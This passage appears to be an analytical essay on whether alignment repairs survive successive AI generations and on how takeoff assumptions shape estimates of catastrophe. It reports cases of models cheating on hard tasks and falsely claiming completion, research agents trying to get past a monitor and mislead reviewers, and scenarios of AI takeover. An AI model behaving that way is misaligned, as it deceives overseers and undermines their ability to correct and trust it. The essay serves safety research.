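| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, with the same methods | The improvement held |
| Two models with 32 and 72 billion parameters | Agents reduced all ten failures together |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.8, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher | An alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the released model |

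These results suggest that a repair method can keep working on a somewhat larger model. They also show that aiming to improve more than one benchmark makes this more likely, since the result didn't generalise when the agents tried to improve only one. A developer that trains a model until one incident stops recurring may be making the same mistake.

The repairs were also partial. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

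The Opus experiment is the closest to what gradualists have in mind, because a weaker model helped to align a stronger one. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and settled on roughly 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the early Opus model scores 158. That gap is about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace, and less than half the width of Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.4 Pro. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about a gap of 10 or 20 points. Sonnet 5 was also trying to improve its score on the same kind of simulated conversations that produced the 65%, whereas in the main experiments those conversations were a separate test.

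Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. So they showed that a method can work again on a larger model, but not that a repaired model stays repaired while its developer trains it to be more capable.

They also worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Their agents tested about 150 methods for fixing each failure, which was practical because each method needed only half an hour of training. Some failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days. If each test took three days, five agents working in parallel would need 90 days to test 150 methods. In a fast takeoff, several more generations of AI might be built before the fix was ready.

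### Repairs that remove only the symptom

Developers can penalise only the misbehaviour they detect. Suppose a model cheats on 100 of every 1,000 training tasks, and its graders catch 90 of those cases. Penalties could eliminate all 90, and the graders would then see no cheating. But the other ten cases earned full marks, so training would have reinforced whatever produced them. A stronger model may find more ways to cheat that its graders miss.

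An introduction to Christiano's November lectures reports that, in practice, models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano calls the existing fixes "promising but partial".

Models also still cheat on the hardest tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. A fix could look complete on ordinary work and still fail at the limit of a model's ability. Since people give stronger models harder work, each new generation may face situations that nobody tested on the last one.

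Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by the AI systems doing the research in the Anthropic study. Most of the 39 resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but ten copied a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor, and eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of these attempts to deceive reached the top three, but the monitor may have missed other cheating.

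One response is to look inside the model, using a method that the startup Goodfire published in November 2026 and Booth describes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Goodfire gave models mathematics puzzles and a file of answers, and told them not to open the file. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers however the models got them, and the models learned to look at the file almost every time. Goodfire then added a probe, a small AI that recognises patterns of internal activity associated with a concept such as cheating, and penalised the models according to what the probe detected. Goodfire says this sharply reduces cheating.

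The method could reach a cause that graders miss, but training might also teach a model to cheat in ways the probe doesn't recognise. Goodfire has tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Goodfire is betting that larger models represent concepts more cleanly and so will be easier to read. The largest size increase in Chen and colleagues' main experiments was 4.7 times, and covering a factor of 300 would take nearly four such increases.

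*Nicholas Decker In Hell* answers the aviation comparison with a thought experiment. Demons enslave Decker and beat him when he makes mistakes or tries to escape, so he learns to do neither. The demons are strong but very slow, and can't supervise him well. They then plan to make a million copies of him and give the copies superhuman strength. The beatings taught Decker that he couldn't get away with escaping, but that would no longer be true for the copies. Aeroplanes don't behave differently when they expect an inspection, so engineers don't have to work out whether one has learned to behave well or only to avoid being caught.

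evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, shows that people can be impressed by current repairs and still doubt that they will last. The author, Evan Hubinger, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Much depends on whether solving alignment requires anything beyond training away misbehaviour that is easy to detect.

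### Irving's shift at the limit of human judgement

Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the Bowkis paper and former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that he expected a "phase shift" as AI goes from human level to superintelligence. Developers have trained and tested today's models mostly in situations where people can still judge the results. They have no data from beyond that point, so he doesn't think they can know whether good behaviour will continue.

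Fixes found on a weaker system could fail on a stronger one even if capability improves smoothly, because AI could still pass the point where people can reliably tell good work from bad. Good behaviour also fails to carry over in Soares's sharp left turn, but Irving attributes the failure more to the quality of supervision.

Irving uses Go as an analogy. A Go program trained only against an opponent of fixed strength learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses, then loses badly to a strong player. He noticed the same habit in himself after playing too many weak opponents. An AI whose training depends on human approval could likewise learn what persuades people. At first, this is nearly the same as learning to do good work, but later the two differ.

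Developers hope to extend human judgement by having AI help with supervision. For example, two AI systems might debate an answer while a person decides which is right. Irving describes experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that had a flaw neither debater could find. The honest debater could only say that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one would ask where the flaw was. Irving says nobody has a good solution. He thinks other ways of using AI to supervise AI could have the same problem, although it may not show up yet because current models lose accuracy after a few rounds of debate.

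Irving described a DeepMind model from around 2022 that avoided racism when answering factual questions but, after some training on poetry, readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that more capable models should be better at applying a rule to new situations, and thought a modern model would understand that the rule also covered poems. Irving agreed that models may be getting better at this but didn't think developers should rely on it as much as they do. He gave the example of Claude Fable, which treated a question about his rental contract as a possible cyberattack.

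Irving thinks the companies' mixture of methods could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. If a model is close enough to good behaviour when it begins to shape its successors' training, each generation might correct the next one's remaining faults. The faults could grow instead if the model isn't close enough or the training method is wrong.

Small steps help less than they seem to, because people can keep falling further behind both agents even while the gap between Agent N and Agent N+1 stays small. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano expects large parts of AI development to soon become "extremely hard" for people to follow, so they will have to rely on AI to review AI.

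Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could go wrong even if no agent is sabotaging the work. Agents trained to produce convincing research will make mistakes that people tend to miss, and their similar training may give them the same blind spots. Suppose people start out giving even odds that Agent N+1 is scheming. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption and so count as one paper, the odds are only 2 to 1, which leaves a one in three chance of scheming.

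Researchers can study some of this before superintelligence exists. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts supervise AI on work that experts can grade, which would show whether a supervision method helps people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Irving's new organisation, Resolution, plans small experiments and mathematical models of the obstacles he expects. Such work could show that a method fails, but it would be weaker evidence that a method will succeed with an AI whose work no expert can grade.

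### How small losses add up

Suppose a repair has a 95% chance of carrying over from one system to the next, and that each step is independent of the others. The chance that it survives n steps is

0.95ⁿ

which is 77% for 5 steps and 36% for 20. On these figures, a developer could reasonably trust the repair at every single step and still expect it to fail somewhere along the way.

A repair should be more likely to carry over when the next system is more similar, so many small steps are not necessarily worse than a few large ones. How much smaller steps help depends on how quickly the chance of failure at each step falls as the steps shrink. The table compares three possibilities for covering the same distance in 20 steps, each a quarter of the original size.

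| How the chance of failure changes with step size | Chance of failure at each smaller step | Chance of surviving all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 5% | 36% |
| It falls in proportion | 1.25% | 78% |
| It falls with the square of the step | 0.31% | 94% |

If the chance that a fix fails at each step shrinks in proportion to the size of the step, 20 small steps are about as safe as 5 large ones. Small steps make a fix more likely to last only if the chance of failure shrinks faster than that. They make it less likely to last if most failures come from something that happens once per system, such as a new round of training. None of the experiments above measured how the chance of failure changes with step size.

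It is also doubtful that the steps are independent. A repair that removes the real cause of a fault may hold at every step, while one that only hides the fault may be bound to fail eventually. If there were a 95% chance that a repair had removed the cause and would last, it would have a 95% chance of surviving all 20 steps. Irving's shift would instead make survival less likely. Suppose 19 of the steps each have a 99% chance of success, but the one that takes AI beyond human judgement has only a 50% chance. The repair then has a 41% chance of surviving them all, and people could learn very little about the difficult step from a long run of earlier successes.

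A fix that fails on a stronger system needn't cause a catastrophe if people notice and replace it. If developers catch and correct four out of five failures, the chance of an uncorrected failure falls from 5% to 1% per step, and the chance of getting through 20 steps without one rises from 36% to 82%. This is a strong reason to value small steps, which give people more chances to notice a problem. Losing the ability to judge AI would be very harmful, because if developers caught none of the failures, the chance would fall back to 36%.

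### Developers that skip the repair

A fix makes a system safer only if the developer applies it. Irving thinks the alignment methods that work may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't, and says developers might be able to use methods that are 2 to 10 times slower during a temporary pause. In a race, if its rival kept going at full speed, a company three months ahead would lose its lead in six months by slowing to half speed, or in a little over three months by slowing to a tenth.

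Keeping a dangerous system out of use may not be enough either. thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes Christiano as saying that if developers delayed deploying a very powerful AI for safety reasons, there would be a good chance of somebody stealing or leaking it, or the techniques for building it. Whoever got the techniques could build the system without the repair, and whoever got the system might be able to train the repair away, since half an hour of training on one chip was enough to change the behaviour of the small models in the Anthropic study.

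Small steps don't solve this problem, and they may make it worse if several developers are also close together, because the most careful one then has little time to spare. Irving thinks even a little government pressure to coordinate could be enough, because it would make it easier for developers to use the slower methods.

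## How takeoff assumptions change estimates of catastrophe from misalignment

A fast takeoff leaves people less time to notice a misaligned AI, repair it and check that the repair works on its successors. Anyone who estimates the probability of catastrophe therefore makes some assumption about takeoff, often without stating it. Splitting the estimate in two makes the assumption explicit:

P(catastrophe) = P(fast) × P(catastrophe given fast) + P(not fast) × P(catastrophe given not fast)

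The total probability of catastrophe is an average of two conditional estimates, one for a fast takeoff and one for any other takeoff, weighted by how likely each is. The total therefore always lies between the two estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 70% after a fast takeoff and 10% otherwise can't reach a total above 70%, however sure they are that takeoff will be fast. Each ten-point increase in their probability of a fast takeoff raises the total by six points. This calculation works for any definition of "fast", as long as the definition stays the same throughout.

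Takeoff speed affects the overall estimate of catastrophe only if the risk given a fast takeoff differs from the risk given a slow one. It makes no difference to someone who thinks misaligned AI would kill everyone at any speed. People in this debate generally expect a fast takeoff to be more dangerous, but it could be safer, because it might leave one developer in complete control. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that a smart enough developer in that position could do everything right without having to lobby the government.

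### Two invented forecasters

Suppose A thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely but dangerous, while B thinks it is very likely and that things will probably go badly whether or not it happens.

| | Chance of fast takeoff | Risk if fast | Risk if not fast | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 70% | 10% | 28% |
| B | 90% | 98% | 80% | 96% |
| A with B's takeoff odds | 90% | 70% | 10% | 64% |
| A with B's conditional risks | 30% | 98% | 80% | 85% |

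A's and B's estimates of catastrophe differ by 68 percentage points. If A first adopts B's odds of a fast takeoff, A's estimate rises by 36 points, or 53% of the gap. If A first adopts B's conditional risks, A's estimate rises to 85%, and adopting B's takeoff odds then adds the remaining 11 points, or 16% of the gap. The share of the disagreement attributed to takeoff therefore depends on which belief A changes first.

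This happens because the odds of a fast takeoff affect the risk estimate more for someone who thinks speed makes a big difference. A fast takeoff adds 60 points of risk on A's view but only 18 on B's. Averaging the two orders is a reasonable convention and would attribute about a third of the gap to takeoff, but there is no single correct split.

If A and B learned that takeoff would be fast, they would put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment at 70% and 98%, a gap of 28 points. If they learned that it would be gradual, they would put it at 10% and 80%, a gap of 70 points. Learning that takeoff would be gradual would therefore increase their disagreement. B's remaining worry would have to come from something other than takeoff speed, such as how hard alignment is or how badly people would respond to warnings.

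### Takeoff in Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith estimates the risk by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, each probability assuming that the earlier premises are true. The premises concern AI that can plan, understands how power would help it, and outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such AI at an affordable cost | 65% |
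| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build a version that won't seek power in unintended ways than one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future can be | 95% |

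The product of the premises' probabilities is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. He had warned that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and that low and high guesses for the premises gave results from 1% to 40%.

None of Carlsmith's six premises is about takeoff, but he discusses it when he explains the fifth. He thinks that AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas, without going on to disempower everyone, especially if takeoff is slower. His 40% for that premise is therefore implicitly an average over different takeoff speeds. For example, suppose that, given the first four premises, there is a 20% chance of a fast takeoff, and that the fifth premise has an 80% chance of being true if takeoff is fast and a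 30% chance if it isn't. The average is then 40%. With his other figures unchanged, the overall risk would be about 10% given a fast takeoff and 4% otherwise.

He thinks a rapid rise in capability would leave less time to learn from failures and would also make correction harder by causing more social upheaval. It would also give a developer or a misaligned AI that was a few months ahead a bigger advantage over everyone else, because more progress would happen in those months.

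Takeoff speed also affects the fourth premise. Carlsmith doubts this premise partly because he expects a good number of early warnings before any really damaging failure, and a fast takeoff would leave little time to act on them. But even if a fast takeoff made the fourth and fifth premises certain, his overall estimate would rise only to about 20%, because the first three premises, on whether people can build such AI, whether they want to, and how hard it is to align, would still be uncertain. A fast takeoff could also raise the probability of the third by cutting short alignment research, though Carlsmith doesn't mention this when he explains his figure.

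### Whether his reviewers disagree about takeoff

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the analysis and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith's collection includes twelve public reviews, with overall probabilities ranging from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). In the summaries of the reviewers' main objections, only Soares and Leopold Aschenbrenner bring up takeoff directly. Four others mention warning shots but not takeoff, and one of them, Neel Nanda, wanted a separate premise for warning shots.

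Kokotajlo's figures show how much of a large disagreement could come from takeoff.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Kokotajlo's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI | 65% | 77% | 1.2 |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Alignment is much harder | 40% | 75% | 1.9 |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 1.4 |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 2.4 |
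| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 1.0 |
| All six multiplied together | 5% | 44% | 8.5 |

Because the premises' probabilities are multiplied together, these ratios don't depend on the order we swap the figures in. The largest, 2.4, is for the fifth premise, where Carlsmith mentions takeoff, and the second largest is for alignment difficulty. Takeoff might explain some of the 2.4. But Kokotajlo's reasons, as summarised, are that suitable warning shots could fail to appear in many ways, and that civilisation probably wouldn't respond well enough. Someone could believe both and still expect a gradual takeoff.

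Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, well above the 44% that his probabilities for the premises imply. He worried that splitting an argument into many steps makes the final estimate too low. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so they might give 90% to each of six premises and end up with 53%, even if they would have given the conclusion a much higher probability when asked directly.

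Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks this is much too low. He gives 85% to Carlsmith's first premise, 95% to alignment being difficult, and 95% to catastrophe given both, which multiply to 77%. He suspects that he and Carlsmith disagree about how plausible a rapid or discontinuous takeoff is. But he also expects civilisation to respond so incompetently that people would probably fail even if alignment weren't very hard.

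Soares gives another reason that step size affects the conditional risk. A very frightening but survivable warning has to come from an AI that can do enormous damage but can't take over. He thinks only a narrow range of capability fits this description. Suppose the range is 6 units wide on some scale. If each system is 3 units better than the last, two systems will fall within it. If each is 24 units better, there is a 75% chance that developers will skip the range entirely, in which case the first AI able to do that much damage will already be able to take over.

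Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, puts the total probability of catastrophe from misalignment at only 0.5%. He expects the first dangerous AI to appear in a world full of other capable systems, which could help people fight it, much as countries and companies keep one another in check. Governments could also cut off its supply of chips or bomb its data centres. He thinks catastrophe requires either "foom" or many AI systems deceiving people in similar ways for years. He writes that "we are doomed" if somebody in a garage could suddenly build very advanced AI in a world like today's.

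Carlsmith replied that the garage scenario was a straw man and that his argument doesn't depend on foom or on a single AI taking over. He imagines a world run by many powerful AI systems, each trying to maximize clicks on a different website. These systems could keep one another in check while humans became unable to compete with any of them. Humans would then be in a position like that of chimpanzees today, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single human rules it. To stay in control, people would need aligned AI that can compete with misaligned AI. Carlsmith thinks that other human advantages, such as better cybersecurity or control over chips, would mostly delay the loss of control.

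Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith disagree mainly about the risk when takeoff is not fast. Aschenbrenner thinks competition would make it very low, and Carlsmith doesn't. Better evidence about the chance of foom could change Aschenbrenner's total a lot, as he says, but it wouldn't settle whether people can keep up with many misaligned systems in a gradual takeoff. The largest single difference between their figures comes from timelines rather than correction, because Aschenbrenner gave only a 25% chance that people would be able to build the relevant kind of AI by 2070.

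### What other stated figures imply

People have given many other probabilities, but for different events and under different conditions. The figures for Yudkowsky are second-hand. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) lists him at over 90%, but only as what he "seems to think", and somebody else guessed his takeoff odds in a 2021 discussion.

| Person and date | Event | Condition | Probability |
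|---|---|---|---|
| Shah, August 2019 | AI causes human extinction by working against people | No extra effort from people focused on the long-term future | About 10% |
| Shah, August 2019 | "Doom" | AI goes from below human level to 10,000 times human level in a week | 70%, maybe more |
| Christiano, 2021 | Fast takeoff, by his economic definition | None stated | 30% |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Fast takeoff, in the intuitive sense | None stated | 70% |
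| Yudkowsky, 2021 (someone else's guess) | Fast takeoff | None stated | 80% |
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 (second-hand) | Human extinction from AI | None stated | Over 90% |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | Realistic efforts to prevent it | 22% |

The odds of a fast takeoff depend heavily on how "fast" is defined. Kokotajlo said that his 70% would become about 85% if "fast" meant failing Christiano's four-year-doubling test. Rob Bensinger, explaining how he thought Yudkowsky saw it, said the economy would pass that test only if developers build the necessary AI, people use it across the economy, regulators allow that, and superintelligence stays at least four years away throughout. Someone could therefore give a high probability to a "fast" takeoff without expecting any jump in capability.

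Shah's 70% is the only conditional estimate of catastrophe in the table that assumes a particular kind of takeoff, in this case a sudden jump in capability. He told AI Impacts that gradual takeoff was definitely a crux for him. His estimates also imply an upper limit on the probability he gave to a jump. If a jump carries a 70% risk and the total risk is 10%, the chance of a jump is at most 14%, which assumes there is no risk without one. If the risk without a jump is 5%, the chance of a jump is about 8%. These limits are rough, because Shah wavered between 80% and 90% for things going well and endorsed the 70% even less than his other numbers.

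Shah's condition is also narrower than a fast takeoff. By "gradual" he meant that an AI twice as capable as a human would come before one three or four times as capable, and he stressed that this needn't take long. So we can't infer from the 90% how worried he would have been about AI that improved smoothly through all those levels in a few months.

Shah's newsletter, *AN #80*, reports that he, Christiano and the other two optimists whom AI Impacts interviewed all thought discontinuities were relatively unlikely. They were also more hopeful than others that researchers would try to fix misalignment as evidence of it grew. So their optimism seems to come from lower estimates of both the odds of a sudden takeoff and the risk if takeoff is gradual.

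If Yudkowsky's odds of a fast takeoff are 80%, as somebody guessed, the same arithmetic implies that takeoff odds could explain at most about half the gap between Christiano's 22% and Yudkowsky's 90%. Suppose all of Christiano's 22% came from the 30% chance of a fast takeoff. The risk given a fast takeoff would then be 73%, and adopting the 80% odds would raise Christiano's total to 59%. If he thought instead that speed made no difference, his total would stay at 22%.

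Similarly, someone who assigns an 80% chance to a fast takeoff and a 90% chance to catastrophe must think slower takeoffs carry at least a 50% risk, even if they expect every fast takeoff to end in catastrophe. That fits Yudkowsky's 2021 statement that everyone would still die in a slower takeoff. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different years, one is a guess about someone else's view, and AI takeover isn't the same event as human extinction. But it suggests that arguing about takeoff alone would leave much of this disagreement in place.

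### When speed stands in for something else

*Thomas Larsen's Shortform* argues that "fast" and "slow" takeoff are bad concepts for AI safety to rely on, partly because they make it easy to add other assumptions without noticing. People may take a slow takeoff to mean that everyone will have recognized the danger, or that alignment will be much easier. Larsen would rather talk about when AI will reach particular milestones.

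This matters for the formula because a conditional estimate includes everything that tends to accompany a fast takeoff, whether or not speed causes it. For example, developers might discover a new way to build AI that works extremely well but that nobody understands. Capability would jump and alignment would be harder, but the difficulty could come from the lack of understanding rather than from the jump.

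Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and the risk of catastrophe is 80% if it is hard and 10% if it is easy, regardless of takeoff speed. Suppose also that the chance of a fast takeoff is 60% if alignment is hard and 20% if it is easy. Alignment is then hard in 75% of fast takeoffs, which gives a risk of 62.5%, and in one-third of slower takeoffs, which gives a risk of 33%. The 29-point difference between these conditional estimates arises because fast takeoffs are more likely when alignment is hard, and shouldn't be read as an effect of speed. Slowing takeoff would not reduce the risk in this example.

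Shah told AI Impacts that if fast takeoff were true, many things about the world would be weird and he wouldn't really understand it. So his 70% estimate reflects some general confusion about such a world, as well as the lack of time to correct anything.

### Christiano's estimates in 2023 and 2026

In 2023 Christiano published a list of guesses about how AI might go wrong, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* turns into diagrams. He gave a 22% chance of AI takeover, with 15 points for takeover by systems that humans build and 7 for takeover by smarter systems that those systems go on to build. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete, with 11 of those points due to takeover, and a 46% chance that humanity has somehow irreversibly messed up its future by the end of those ten years. People could quote any of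 these three totals as Christiano's probability of "doom". He advised treating his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% the next.

None of these figures is conditional on a particular takeoff speed. In a discussion of them, Christiano gave about a 50% chance that AI built by humans would take over if nobody made any effort to prevent it, compared with 15% overall. If people never made an effort, even with later generations of AI, he thought takeover might be 80–90% likely. He doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent condition, partly because it is hard to separate voluntary measures from government regulation.

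By November 2026, Christiano was much more alarmed. In his first Hinton Lecture, he says there is a high risk of AI takeover within the next three years. He doesn't think the probability can be derived from any model or comparable past event, but he feels takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

In the podcast interview that thezvi quotes, he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He describes the danger over that year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers move at full speed. These figures are roughly consistent, since a one in three chance of superintelligence within the year would mean a risk of about 17% if it then had a 50% chance of taking over almost at once.

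It would be easy to conclude that Christiano's estimate has risen from 22% to 50% since 2023, but those figures have different conditions.

| | 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With realistic efforts to prevent takeover | 22% | "Exceptionally high", with no figure |
| With little or no effort | About 50%, for AI that humans build | Near 50% |
| Period | Almost all within ten years of powerful AI, whenever that arrives | High risk within three years, and nearer 10% than 1% within one |

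The two figures of about 50% are the closest match, and comparing them suggests hardly any change. They aren't fully comparable, because developers who build AI as quickly and easily as they can might still take some precautions that take little effort. The comparison lacks an overall estimate for 2026 that allows for realistic policy, which Christiano hopes is much lower than 50%. But he also told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die. Cancer and heart disease each cause something like a fifth to a quarter of deaths in rich countries, so he may be thinking of a figure above 20% for death alone, though this inference relies heavily on one sentence of a lecture.

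The pace of AI progress seems to explain most of the change in how soon Christiano expects the danger. In the interview, he says the most obvious error in his predictions is that AI has moved much faster than he anticipated. He names two large updates from the previous two months, both about speed: how well AI now does research in computer science and mathematics, and METR's findings at Anthropic. thezvi remarks that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is very close to the one he might have described in 2016.

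Expecting superintelligence sooner can greatly increase someone's estimate of near-term risk, even if their view of alignment stays the same. Suppose they think superintelligence would have a 30% chance of taking over. If they give it a 10% chance of arriving within three years, the risk over that period is about 3%. If they raise the chance of arrival to 70%, the risk rises to 21%. Faster progress could also raise the 30% by leaving people less time to correct problems, which would increase the risk further.

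It is harder to tell how much the evidence of misbehaviour has changed Christiano's estimate. In 2023 he said it was quite unclear how hard the problem was. He didn't know whether AI would behave well in order to deceive its developers, or whether models trained to answer easy questions honestly would stay honest on hard ones. Since then he has seen models cheat, lie and manipulate people for higher scores, and he considers the July attack close to the pattern of a takeover attempt. One might expect this to raise his conditional estimate. For example, suppose he had started at even odds that alignment was hard, with a risk of 80% if it was and 20% if it wasn't, for a total of 50%. If the misbehaviour was three times as likely if alignment was hard, his total should have risen to 65%.

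Perhaps Christiano's estimate didn't rise because he had expected misbehaviour like this all along, or because good news about alignment offset it. Or his estimate may have risen without his published figures showing it, since a move from 50% to 65% is well within the day-to-day variation he reported in his answers. He hasn't said what his estimate would be if he had seen the same fast progress without the misbehaviour, so we can't use those figures to separate the effect of fast progress from the effect of misbehaviour.

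His 2026 condition also differs from an ordinary forecast of takeoff speed because people can choose whether to meet it. Suppose there is an even chance that developers race ahead, and that the risk of takeover is 50% if they do and 20% if they don't. The overall risk is then 35%. An agreement that cut the chance of a race to one in five would reduce it to 26%, but only if going slower itself lowers the risk and people use the extra time to make AI safer.
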